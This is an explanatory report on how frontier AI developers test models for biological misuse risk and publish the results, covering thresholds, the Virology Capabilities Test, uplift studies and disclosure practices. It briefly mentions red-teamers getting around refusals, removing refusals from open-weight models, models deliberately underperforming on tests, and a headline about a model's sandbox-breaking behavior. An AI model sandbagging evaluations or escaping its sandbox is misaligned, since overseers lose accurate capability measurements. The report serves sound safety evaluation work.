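# How frontier AI developers share biological evaluation results, and why the methods remain basic

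## What biological evaluations are and who sees the results

A biological evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model has knowledge or skills that could help someone cause biological harm. Frontier developers, the companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level, run these tests on new models, typically before release. Some describe the results in a model report, a published document about the model's testing that is also called a model card or system card. Others share the results only with a few outsiders, or with nobody.

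Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious use of the company's models, told The Irish Times in *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that the information used to make a biological weapon is also used to make antidotes and vaccines. A developer that wants its model to help with drug discovery therefore has to find out how much the same help would aid someone planning an attack. People who want to commit a biological attack have rarely had the training to do it, and the worry is that a capable model could narrow that gap. How much it would do so is disputed. When Transformer published *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, no AI-enabled biological attack had occurred, and informed people disagreed about the danger on limited evidence.

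### What a result decides

Developers use the results to judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards. Companies word their thresholds differently, but according to the Frontier Model Forum's May 2025 brief, *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, most concern whether the model significantly enables people with limited scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources available to them. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

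There is no agreed measure of "significantly", and the Forum concedes that developers must use their judgement. The baseline also varies across the policies the Forum collected. OpenAI measured a model's help against the tools available in 2021, while Amazon measured it against the tools and research that are public now. If the baseline is updated over time, each new model is compared with better free tools, and a steady rise in what novices can do may never register as a large step. A fixed baseline avoids this problem but doesn't reflect the tools people have today.

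METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the safety policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The companies commit to two kinds of protection for a model that crosses a threshold. The first is guarding the model's weights, the numerical parameters of a trained model, because a thief who had them could run the model without the developer's controls. The second is limiting the model in use, for example with software that blocks suspicious queries. Nine of the twelve policies also set conditions for halting a release. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, now requires large frontier developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds. Because these protections depend on evaluation results, a developer that wrongly finds the ability present will restrict useful biology for everyone, while one that misses it will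 release the model without the protections it needed.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes a common order for these evaluations. The developer first compares the new model with an older one that it has already judged safe to release. If the new model is consistently weaker at biology, the evaluation can stop. Otherwise, the developer tests the model for particular skills that experts regard as bottlenecks, meaning that a novice who lacks them is unlikely to succeed. If no clear bottleneck remains, the developer can add safeguards as a precaution or simulate a long part of the threat by having novices work through a stand-in task. In practice, these steps often overlap.

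### The kinds of test

In December 2024 the Frontier Model Forum published a taxonomy that sorts biological evaluations into benchmarks, red-team exercises and controlled studies. It counts agentic tasks, in which a model acts instead of only answering questions, as benchmarks, but they differ enough from question-and-answer tests to need their own description. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists the same three principal methods under slightly different names. Baker's yeast, which is harmless and familiar, can serve as the example subject for all of them.

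A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which evaluators run on a model without human participants. For example, a question about yeast might describe a flask in which growth stopped overnight and offer five explanations, one of them correct. Benchmarks are the cheapest way to compare models because software can usually score the answers and evaluators can reuse the same questions on later models. Several developers use a benchmark called the Virology Capabilities Test.

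In an agentic task, the model receives tools, such as a programming environment, and a goal that takes many steps to reach. For example, an evaluator might give it growth measurements from fifty yeast cultures, ask it to write a working program that finds the best sugar concentration, and score the program. This measures whether the model could do part of the work itself, rather than just explain it.

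In red teaming, experts probe a model with open-ended questions to find dangerous help it can give. In the yeast version, a microbiologist poses as a beginner, asks how to start a first culture and follows each answer with a harder question, to see whether the model catches beginners' mistakes. On a dangerous subject, the expert would also try to get around the model's refusals. Because the questions aren't fixed in advance, red teaming can reveal risks that no benchmark author thought of. Its usual weakness is the lack of a comparison. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), red-team reports rarely measure what a motivated person could have done with an ordinary web search, so an alarming transcript may show help that was already easy to find online.

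An uplift study supplies that comparison by measuring how well people do a task with a model and without it. It is the usual form of the Forum's "controlled study". For example, sixty volunteers with no laboratory training might each write a plan for growing yeast. A randomly chosen half would use only the internet, and the rest would use the internet and a model. Graders who do not know which group each plan came from mark them all, and the difference between the two groups' average marks is the uplift. If the volunteers then grow the yeast at a bench, the study is a wet-lab trial. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* cites a written uplift study from March 2026 by Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley, which compared novices who had several leading models with novices who had only internet search. Uplift studies come closest to answering the question in the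 threshold, but they need recruits, graders and weeks of work, and with a few dozen participants chance can hide a real effect.

All of these tests can measure ability, and benchmarks and red teaming can also measure whether a developer's safeguards hold. The Forum calls tests of safeguards "safeguard evaluations" to distinguish them from tests of ability. A model that refuses every question about a subject may still be able to answer them, and someone may later find a way to get those answers. Developers therefore often test ability on a version of the model that has finished its training for use but does not yet have its safeguards.

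### What a score can show

Ruling out means showing by test that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Suppose a novice cannot succeed without expert troubleshooting advice, and a multiple-choice quiz on troubleshooting is easier than giving such advice in a real laboratory. A model that fails the quiz cannot give the novice the advice they need.

Passing the quiz does not show that a model could guide an untrained person through a failing experiment, which is a harder task. Even with excellent guidance, that person would still need a laboratory and materials. The Forum therefore treats its threshold mainly as a reason for further assessment or more safeguards, not as a measure of harm. Evidence that a model would raise the real-world risk has to come from tests closer to the real task, and even a trial on harmless yeast or its equivalent is still some distance from it.

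Ruling out also has weaknesses. The experts may have picked the wrong bottleneck, or an attacker may find a way around it. A low score on a very hard quiz proves little, since a model could fail it and still know more than enough to help a beginner. A low score may also result from weak elicitation. Elicitation means the prompts, tools, settings and extra training that evaluators use to draw out a model's best performance, and a model that scores badly when evaluators put little effort into this may do well for a user who tries harder. The Forum also advises evaluators to check whether the model refused the questions or deliberately underperformed before they interpret a low score as a lack of ability.

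As AI models improve, these tests become saturated, meaning that scores are so high that the tests no longer distinguish between models. Developers then usually write a harder test, which can rank models again but is worse at ruling out an ability, because failing a harder test proves less. A developer whose models pass all the easy tests has to assume that the ability is present or pay for slower studies with human participants.

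Readers also need context to interpret a score. For example, a model report might give only one result, 60% on a test of 100 laboratory troubleshooting questions.

To interpret a model's score, the reader needs a human baseline, meaning the score that people of a stated skill level get on the same test. A score of 60% is worrying if biologists with doctorates average 35%, but close to reassuring if first-year undergraduates average 75%.

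Question format matters as much. If a model can answer a share *k* of the questions and picks at random among *n* options on the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/*n*. A score of 60% implies that the model could answer half the questions if each had five options, but only a fifth of them if each had two. Guessing earns almost nothing on open-ended questions, so the same score there would imply that the model could answer close to 60% of them.

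The score also depends on elicitation. Perhaps the model refused 30 of the 100 questions and the evaluator marked each refusal as wrong. If it answered 60 of the other 70 correctly, or 86%, a user who got past the refusals would find it much more knowledgeable than the headline score of 60% suggested. Chance adds an uncertainty of about ten points either way on a test of this length.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, includes a made-up example of how a developer could handle the same number properly. The evaluators declare in advance that a score below 60%, the average for science undergraduates, will count as strong evidence against expert-level troubleshooting ability. A score above 60% will count only as minor evidence for it and lead to more testing. In another made-up example from the standard, a model averages 47.3%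 under ordinary conditions and reaches 63.7% with extra supporting software, more computing time and the best of five attempts. With a gap that large, the same model could fall above or below a 60% threshold depending on how it was tested.

### Where a result can go

Two terms recur when developers decide who may see a result. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Publishing a test question with a full expert answer about a dangerous procedure would create one. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to a particularly potent idea or fact, even one that is already public. Bostrom reasons that an adversary must search among countless ways to do harm, so a defender who publicly worries about one of them shortens the search.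 A published finding that a named model is unusually good at one dangerous subject could create an attention hazard even if it contains no instructions.

Developers share evaluation results most widely through public model reports. Anyone can read these, including scientists who might find an error in the method and people looking for a model to misuse.

A trusted network is a narrower audience. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* lists government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key vendors and third-party facilitators as possible members. Recipients can compare methods in detail, and the public normally doesn't see what they share. Developers can also bring in outside assessors to confirm an evaluation or a safety claim, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes. These assessors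 may see results without publishing them.

The Forum lists government agencies among trusted networks, but disclosure to a government is different because a government can test the model itself and has powers that a rival company lacks. It can also vouch for details the public cannot see. McCaslin and colleagues propose that a developer who leaves sensitive details out of a model report should give them to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and print that party's statement in the report. Governments have not settled how much should become public. At a 2025 meeting, an international network of nine countries and the European Union agreed that evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. However, *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, an account by the UK's AI Security Institute, lists what information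 to share among the questions still open.

A developer can share different parts of one evaluation through several of these routes. It might publish the score in the model report, share the detailed method within a trusted network, and tell only a government agency about a specific way around the safeguards. It can also keep the result inside the company, in which case outsiders can't tell whether the model scored low, scored high, or was never tested.

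## Which developers publish biological results

The clearest baseline is a June 2025 count by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. For *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) read the model reports of eight developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek. They counted a release as having biological evaluations if its developer reported running them and gave at least a line or two about the methods and results. A developer that did not meet this low standard had told readers almost nothing about any biological evaluations it ran.

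### The count in June 2025

Anthropic reported ten biological evaluations for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI reported four in a joint report on o3 and o4-mini. Google DeepMind reported five for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Ho and Berg still judged its testing less comprehensive than OpenAI's. Four of Google DeepMind's five evaluations were closed-ended questions that software could grade. Meta wrote that it had tested its Llama 4 models for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive risks, but the only detail it gave was that the work included red teaming, which hardly meets a strict reading of Epoch's criterion.

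Ho and Berg found nothing to show whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had run biological evaluations. xAI came closest, saying in a draft of its risk management framework that it had "examined utilizing" four such tests, but it had not released any information about whether it used them.

The totals depend on how tests are counted, and they are a poor guide to how much a reader can learn from a report. Ho and Berg counted ten for Anthropic, treating LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark from the research organisation FutureHouse, as one test. Anthropic ran four parts of it, so counting them separately would give thirteen. The ten also include three uplift studies or red-teaming exercises, which take far more work than a quiz. Anthropic was the only developer that explicitly claimed to have run a biological uplift study on its current models.

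Developers had also changed how much they reported about biological evaluations, some adding detail and others cutting it. Anthropic's report on Claude 3 gave several paragraphs to two or three biological evaluations, and about fifteen months later its report on Claude 4 gave them more than ten pages. Ho and Berg thought OpenAI's biological section for o3 and o4-mini looked substantially shorter than the ones for o1 and o3-mini. A company's practice in one release is weak evidence about its next, so the 2025 count may not reflect current practice.

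### OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026

The 2025 description of OpenAI is out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, covers the flagship GPT-6.2 Astra and a second model, GPT-6.2 Sol. It has separate sections on the tests for two biological thresholds, "High" and "Critical". Roughly, a model at the High level could meaningfully help people with few resources and a moderate scientific background, and one at the Critical level could do the same for well-resourced experts. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's conclusion that both models meet the High threshold for biology and chemistry.

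Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, reports that the card's biological material runs from page 7 to page 22, and picks out several exercises that were new to him. In one, Bio-Probe, the model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis and estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. Seven academics supplied 21 results that were not yet public, so the model could not recall the answers from published papers. Another, EUREKA-Bench, tests whether the model can invent methods for prediction problems in computational biology, and grades each method's accuracy and novelty separately.

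Outsiders carried out two more evaluations. Sequitur Research measured how much of a simulated laboratory project the model could complete alone. The project involved three harmless organisms and would take weeks in reality. OpenAI said it does not yet have a threshold for a worrying result. It also invited two experts in pandemic science to look for dangerous ideas using a version of the model without safeguards. OpenAI withheld their specific findings to avoid what Bostrom called an attention hazard, but published their overall verdict that the model was weak at open-ended thinking about biological threats.

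OpenAI also reports more tests than it used to. Its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), issued less than three weeks earlier for a separate model, lists eight biological and chemical tests. Ho and Berg had counted four for o3 and o4-mini.

Access for outside testers has changed too. In 2025 Ho and Berg observed that third parties often might not get the newest models before release, and that SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, had published only one red-teaming evaluation. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 for a week in April 2026, before its release, and later published its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio first received access to the current flagship on 26 October, about three weeks before the public could use it.

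Anthropic also still publishes biological results. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) presents two versions of one underlying model. Fable has strong biological safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing biomedical research must apply for Mythos. The accompanying system card includes an exercise in which people worked on a scenario about bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. According to extracts in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. However, no submission so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

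Anthropic did not place the model at CB-2, the higher of its two biological thresholds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, released on 1 September, explains that a CB-1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, while a CB-2 model could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. The company judged that version to have reached CB-1 but not CB-2, "with some uncertainty".

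Outsiders' role in Anthropic's biological testing is less clear. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) names the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR as testers of the model before release but does not say whether any of them examined biology.

### The other developers

The table lists these two November 2026 reports alongside the June 2025 position of the other six developers in Epoch's count. Those six rows may be out of date for current models. Google, for example, has since released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which SecureBio had tested by the spring of 2026, and Gemini 4 Neon, which appears in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs*. Epoch's count did not include the Chinese developers Moonshot, Zhipu and Xiaomi, so it gives no evidence about them.

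| Developer | Release and date the row describes | Biological results published | Number of tests | Outsiders involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Yes | At least four | Yes: SecureBio, Sequitur Research and two pandemic experts |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | Yes | At least one (ten for Claude Opus 4 in 2025) | Three outside testers; biological role not established |
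| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro, June 2025 | Yes | Five | Epoch classed three of the tests as external |
| Meta | Llama 4, June 2025 | Testing mentioned, no results | Not given | Not established |
| xAI | All releases to June 2025 | None found | None found | None found |
| Mistral | All releases to June 2025 | None found | None found | None found |
| Alibaba | All releases to June 2025 | None found | None found | None found |
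| DeepSeek | All releases to June 2025 | None found | None found | None found |
| Moonshot, Zhipu, Xiaomi | Not in Epoch's count | Not established | Not established | Not established |

### Whether few developers still publish

The claim that few developers publish biological results was fair in June 2025, when only three of eight gave results in any detail, and it may still be fair. Of the eleven developers in the table, OpenAI and Anthropic clearly publish biological results for their current flagships. If Google DeepMind still publishes them and Meta has begun to, the total is four. At least two of the other seven would also have to publish to make a majority. That could have happened, especially as some governments now require disclosure, so repeating the 2025 claim today would require checking each company.

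The phrase is misleading when measured by share of the most capable models. In December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest scores on SecureBio's plot of Virology Capabilities Test results by release date, above the earlier GPT-6 Astra. All three come from the two developers that demonstrably publish. SecureBio reported in the spring that Gemini 3.1 Pro was the first model to outscore every human expert who had taken the test, and its developer, Google DeepMind, was still publishing biological results in 2025. The test covers only virology, but it is more relevant here than a general ranking of models would be.

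The models most likely to set a new record in biology come from companies that report something about it, though that doesn't mean the reports are good. The missing reports are mostly for models behind the leaders, where they might seem less important.

### What outsiders have measured

When a developer does not report a score, there is often no other source for it. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compiled about 100,000 reported results on AI benchmarks of all kinds, covering 5,816 models. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. That figure is not specific to biology, where a few outside groups have tested models from many companies on the same questions.

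*LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, a 2025 preprint, covers 27 models from all the major AI companies on eight benchmarks. The best score on the text-only part of the Virology Capabilities Test rose more than fourfold over about three years, and OpenAI's o3 did twice as well as expert virologists. The tests were run independently, so the comparison could include models from companies that had published no results.

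SecureBio has since built a public dashboard on a larger scale. It covers nine companies, more than three years of models and over a dozen measures, including how well models refuse dangerous requests, and it combines the capability scores into a single index. Epoch had found only four developers reporting any biological testing in 2025, so the dashboard very probably includes some that had reported none. SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5 also compares that model with leading open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

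SecureBio runs every model under identical settings, which makes its scores easier to compare than figures from different companies' reports. Reuel and colleagues found that when several organisations reported the same measure, their results differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. In 2025 Ho and Berg complained that readers rarely knew how one company's model would do on another company's test. SecureBio's dashboard largely solves this problem for its own tests, but it can't for tests that a developer keeps to itself, such as an uplift study with a private grading scheme.

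By mid-2025, government institutes had added little about the companies that don't publish their own results. Ho and Berg noted that the biological evaluations published by the British and American institutes covered only Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and a group of models that the British institute tested in May 2024 without naming them. Both named models come from companies that publish their own results. A score for an unnamed model may show how quickly the field is moving, but nobody can use it to decide whether a particular company's product needs more safeguards.

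Outside testing also works much better when the developer cooperates. Claude Opus 4 refused to answer more than 90% of a SecureBio test about human pathogens, so its score reflects only the few questions it answered. OpenAI turned off its biological content filter for SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5, which refused only 0.1% of the same test. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI supplied a version with no biological safeguards, along with advice on getting the model's best performance. Evaluators get neither this access nor this advice when the developer of a closed model doesn't communicate with them.

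### Why silence matters more for open-weight models

Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek, three of the four developers for which Epoch found no biological evaluation results, have released many of their leading models with open weights, and Meta did the same with Llama 4. Anyone can copy such a model and run it on their own hardware, so a developer that discovers a dangerous capability after release cannot withdraw the copies already made.

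A company that keeps a model's weights and serves the model from its own computers can change the safeguards at any time. Anthropic runs software that blocks most biology research tasks on Fable and passes the request to another model, Opus 5, as Help Net Security describes. The company can tighten or loosen that software as it learns more, and in the latest version it cut biology blocks by about 40%. During testing, an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with its filters off, refused only 2.1% of the requests in one of SecureBio's tests of dangerous help. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of them. OpenAI could also have corrected the fault for every user after release.

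The developer of an open-weight model has no such second chance. Users can run the model without the developer's filters, and someone with the right skills can train it to stop refusing. The developer can publish a safer version but can't recall the copies people have already downloaded. A test can therefore prevent harm only if someone runs it before release, while the developer still controls who has the model.

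The number of developers that publish no biological results matters even if the most capable models come from companies that do publish, because capability thresholds depend on what a model can help people do, not on its rank. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, where expert virologists average about 22%. A model with half of Astra's score would still beat the average expert, and that would make it difficult to rule out a dangerous ability.

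Open weights make independent testing easier, since researchers need no permission, can remove refusals, and can repeat each other's work on exactly the same model years later. When a developer publishes no biological results, outsiders can therefore learn more about its model if the weights are open. Some of these developers may also have tested their models privately and found little cause for concern. But neither point helps if the first worrying result comes after release, because the weights can't be recalled.

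The timing of publication also matters. OpenAI published its report on GPT-6.2 on the day it released the model, which was soon enough because OpenAI can still alter or withdraw the model. A developer cannot withdraw open weights after releasing them, so outside scientists could act on a report only if the developer published it before the weights.

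## The Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark several developers use

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is the clearest example of a biological benchmark with scores that readers can compare across developers. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each reported results on a version of it in spring 2025, and SecureBio, which created it, also runs it on new models. Comparisons require care because evaluators have used different answer formats for the questions, and in one case the choice of format seems to have hidden a real improvement.

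### How SecureBio wrote the questions

SecureBio designed the test to measure whether a model could help someone whose experiment had gone wrong, whereas many science benchmarks resemble written exams and reward recall of facts. Such help depends on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that researchers learn from colleagues and their own failures and seldom write down. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how the organisation collected this knowledge from virologists. SecureBio recruited them by email and at a conference, requiring at least one year of graduate-level research experience. The recruits had almost six years on average, and 68 of them contributed more than 500 questions drawn from problems in their own laboratories.

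Other experts then reviewed and edited each question, with neither side knowing the other's identity. SecureBio also removed every question that non-experts could answer by searching the web. This left 322 questions, 221 with an image and 101 with only text. To answer a typical question, a person or model must work out what went wrong in an experiment or what to do next.

Because the questions were checked against web search, a model that answers correctly offers something a beginner could not readily have found with the search engines of the time. Most red teaming does not include such a comparison.

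SecureBio chose methods with dual-use potential, which serve vaccine research but could also help an attacker, and added some closely related ones. It left out general molecular and cell biology, as well as a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous. The test covers standard techniques that researchers use every day, and SecureBio cautions that VCT does not measure hazardousness as such.

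### Why experts averaged 22.1%

To get a human baseline, SecureBio gave each virologist questions only from the specialties they had named. The virologists averaged 22.1% even though, as Ho and Berg point out, they could use the internet. (A chart SecureBio published in December 2026 gives 21.6%.) The scoring partly explains why this average looks so low for people answering questions in their own specialties.

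In the multiple-response format, which SecureBio recommends, each question comes with a list of statements, and an answer counts only if it includes every correct statement and no incorrect one. If two of the five explanations in the earlier question about yeast that stopped growing overnight were correct, someone who picked only one of them would score zero. There are 2⁵ − 1 = 31 ways to choose at least one explanation from five, so a random guess succeeds about 3% of the time, compared with 20% if the question asked for a single correct explanation.

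Small errors also add up quickly. If a person judges each statement correctly with probability *p*, and the judgements are independent, the chance of getting all *n* statements right is *pⁿ*. With five statements, someone who is right about 74% of individual statements would score 22%, and someone who is right about 91% would score roughly 61%. This is only an illustration, because judgements about a single experiment are not independent and the questions need not have five statements. But someone who scores 22% could still know a good deal of virology.

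Each answer in the key represents what a few virologists agreed on, and SecureBio concluded that individual experts were worse at identifying this consensus than it had expected. It thinks models do better because they can combine the scattered advice of many specialists in their training text. The test results are consistent with that explanation but don't prove it. SecureBio also found a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with the key. If some of those are errors in the key, even a perfect virologist would score below 100%, by an unknown amount.

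### The same models in two formats

OpenAI's report on o3 used a simpler format, in which the model picks one correct answer. o3 scored 59%, and so did the earlier model o1. Anyone reading that report would have concluded that OpenAI's newer model was no better at troubleshooting virology experiments. But when SecureBio later tested both models in the multiple-response format, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%, as Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) recount in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*

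Reed and colleagues suggest that models may have saturated the easier format. A model can often spot the best option on a list while being wrong about several others, so extra knowledge may stop raising its score. This is plausible, but the comparison wasn't well controlled. OpenAI used an early question set that differed slightly from the final one, and the two organisations may have prompted the models differently. OpenAI also could not have followed SecureBio's recommendation, which came out after the o3 report.

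The format also affects comparisons with people. SecureBio measured the expert baseline of 22.1% in the multiple-response format, so the o3 score to compare with it is 44%, which is about twice as high. Using o3's single-answer score of 59% would make the model look nearly three times as good as the experts. Google DeepMind also reported single-answer results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, under the test's former name, VMQA, while Anthropic used the multiple-response format for Claude Opus 4. Three developers had reported results on the same benchmark within about ten weeks, but readers could not compare the three scores directly.

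### Scores from 2024 to late 2026

SecureBio's own measurements don't have this problem. They show that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median expert. The table gives later scores on the full test.

| Model | Date | Score | Position against the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Version of October 2024 | 33.6% | 75th percentile |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Spring 2025 | 37.6% | 81st percentile |
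| o3 | Released April 2025 | 43.8% | Above 94% of them |
| GPT-5.5 | Tested April 2026 | 52.0% | Above all of them |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Released June 2026 | About 54% | Above all of them |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Released November 2026 | About 61% | Far above the median |

The best score rose by about eight points in the year after o3 and by another nine in the seven months after that. These figures show no sign of a plateau. The result for GPT-6.2 Astra excludes questions the model refused to answer, so it measures the model's ability rather than its safeguards.

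SecureBio reports a score of 52.0% plus or minus 0.3 points for GPT-5.5, from at least ten runs. A margin that narrow can only describe how much the score varied between runs on the same questions. If SecureBio had written a different set of 322 questions of the same kind, the score could easily have differed by five points. GPT-6.2 Astra's lead of roughly three points over GPT-6 Astra is therefore good evidence that it does better on these questions, but weaker evidence that it is better at virology troubleshooting in general.

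Whether VCT has saturated depends on whether scores are compared with the expert baseline or the maximum score. Anthropic's report on Claude 4 described the test as saturated because the model had passed the expert baseline. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, since the best score by any model was then 43.8%. Later models proved them right by adding 17 points, which showed that the test could still distinguish between models long after they had outscored most virologists.

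The comparison with people stopped being informative sooner. Once a model has outscored every expert who took the test, its percentile cannot rise. The increase from 52% to 61% shows that models are still improving, but there is no human score to help readers interpret those nine points. Seth Donoughe, who led SecureBio's AI group, expects this to become a general problem. Donoughe argues in *When AI outgrows our best scientists* that once models outperform the most capable scientists, those scientists can no longer supply the correct answers that a harder test would need.

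SecureBio has also produced a second version, VCT-v2, which it describes as more resistant to shortcuts. A shortcut is any feature of a question that reveals the answer to someone without the relevant knowledge. For example, correct statements might tend to be longer or more carefully qualified, and a model that had learned this pattern could score well without understanding the experiment. According to SecureBio, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both versions. If the two are otherwise equally difficult, the shortcuts SecureBio removed contributed little to this model's score. That is reassuring about the original test, but only for the shortcuts its creators noticed.

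### Two benchmarks that saturated earlier

The other biological benchmarks that developers reported most often in 2025 were parts of FutureHouse's LAB-Bench and of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). By June, models were scoring close to the maximum on both.

WMDP has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. Ho and Berg thought many of them resembled a science quiz. This may be because WMDP was designed for a different purpose, to help researchers make models "unlearn" hazardous knowledge. LAB-Bench is closer to laboratory work, but it was designed to test whether models could assist biologists in general, not to measure dangerous skills. In one part, ProtocolQA, the model has to find errors inserted into published laboratory protocols. Ho and Berg doubted that invented errors resemble the ones people make in practice, and noted that someone planning an attack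 could simply look up the correct protocol.

These easier tests were useful for ruling out dangerous capabilities only while models still failed them. Ho and Berg suggest that developers kept reporting results from them partly because the tests already existed and partly because they allow comparisons between companies.

Saturation can also affect only some of a benchmark's questions. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, applied item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how difficult each question is and how sharply it separates stronger from weaker models. They found that many tasks no longer provide information, but a harder group still does. Recent progress was concentrated in difficult tasks that they had reason to think were relevant to real-world risk. An average over all the questions would partly conceal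 this progress, because it includes easy questions that every model already answers correctly.

### What a score above the experts leaves open

An expert prepares each VCT question before the model sees it. Someone has already noticed that the experiment failed, picked out the relevant details and taken a usable photograph, which a novice might not manage. SecureBio accepts this objection "to some degree", but replies that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can bring a beginner to the point of getting stuck, and that its contributors chose problems where people are most likely to fail without experienced guidance.

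VCT also measures only single-turn conversations, as Bryce Cai, a researcher at SecureBio, acknowledges in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*. Real troubleshooting goes on for weeks, and the advice in one round depends on what happened in the last. A model might do better under these conditions because it could request missing details, or worse because its mistakes could accumulate, and VCT doesn't test which.

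Critics of the idea that language models raise biological risk stress that people can acquire some skills only by handling equipment, and that a suitable laboratory is hard to obtain. No written test measures either obstacle. Ho and Berg suspect that the argument from manual skill is somewhat overstated, because virologists don't seem to rank such skill far above the other obstacles. Donoughe reports that scientists tend to overestimate how hard it is to put their knowledge into words, which would make more of it available to a model than they suppose. Both points concern skills and knowledge, and a person would still need a laboratory.

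AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* draws a more alarming conclusion from the 2025 results. It argues that long training has kept the number of people with dangerous skills small, and that public AI systems now risk turning amateurs into capable threats. The argument is strongest for the part of training that consists of getting advice, and weaker for everything else a doctoral student learns in six years at a bench, which VCT does not measure.

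Two other objections to the test, about its format and its coverage, are weaker than they look. Ho and Berg point out that models did better on VCT when they wrote full answers than when they had to select every correct statement from a list, so the list format doesn't make the test easier for them than giving advice. SecureBio left out the most hazardous virology, so a high VCT score might not extend to it, but SecureBio has a separate test in the same style on human pathogens of particular concern. GPT-5.5 scored 64.7% on that test, again above every expert who took it. The questions are different, so the two scores don't show which subject the model knows better, but there is no sign that it lacks knowledge of the more hazardous material.

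A high VCT score removes one reason to think that a novice would fail. Only studies of novices, either taking the test with a model's help or working in a laboratory, can show whether they would succeed. Even trained people may not use available help. After finishing the benchmark, SecureBio asked some of the benchmark's contributors whether a model that matched their performance would make them more productive. Almost all expected large gains, but none were using a language model at work.

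### How SecureBio protects the questions

Any of these scores will overstate a model's ability if the model saw the answers during training, because it can repeat them from memory. Evaluators call this contamination. It can happen by accident, because developers collect enormous amounts of text from the internet and may include a leaked copy of a test without noticing.

SecureBio shares some of its tests with developers, including VCT, on which developers have reported their own results. According to Ben Mueller, a colleague of Donoughe, SecureBio withholds a newer test of whether models can operate specialised biological software, and reserves it for independent assessment. SecureBio's contracts forbid developers to train on any part of its tests.

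SecureBio's statement of principles lists several safeguards that don't depend on trusting developers. The most useful is a holdout set, which consists of questions that SecureBio never shares externally. It regularly runs models on these questions and compares the results with those on the shared ones. Suppose a model scored 75% on the shared questions and 60% on a holdout set of equal difficulty. The gap would suggest that the model had trained on the shared questions. But this comparison can't detect whether a developer has trained its model on thousands of similar troubleshooting problems, because both scores would rise together. That rise might partly reflect real skill and partly practice at this particular kind of question.

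SecureBio also adds canary strings, which are unique sequences of characters, to its test files. Developers can filter out training documents that contain these strings, and SecureBio can search for them online to find leaked copies. If a model can reproduce one of the strings, it has probably trained on a file that contained it.

When SecureBio runs private tests for a developer, it withholds the solutions and scoring rules and reports only overall results, so that the developer cannot identify particular questions and train the model to pass them. This protection is harder to apply to VCT, because a developer that marks the test itself presumably needs the answers. The holdout questions therefore matter more for VCT than for the private tests.

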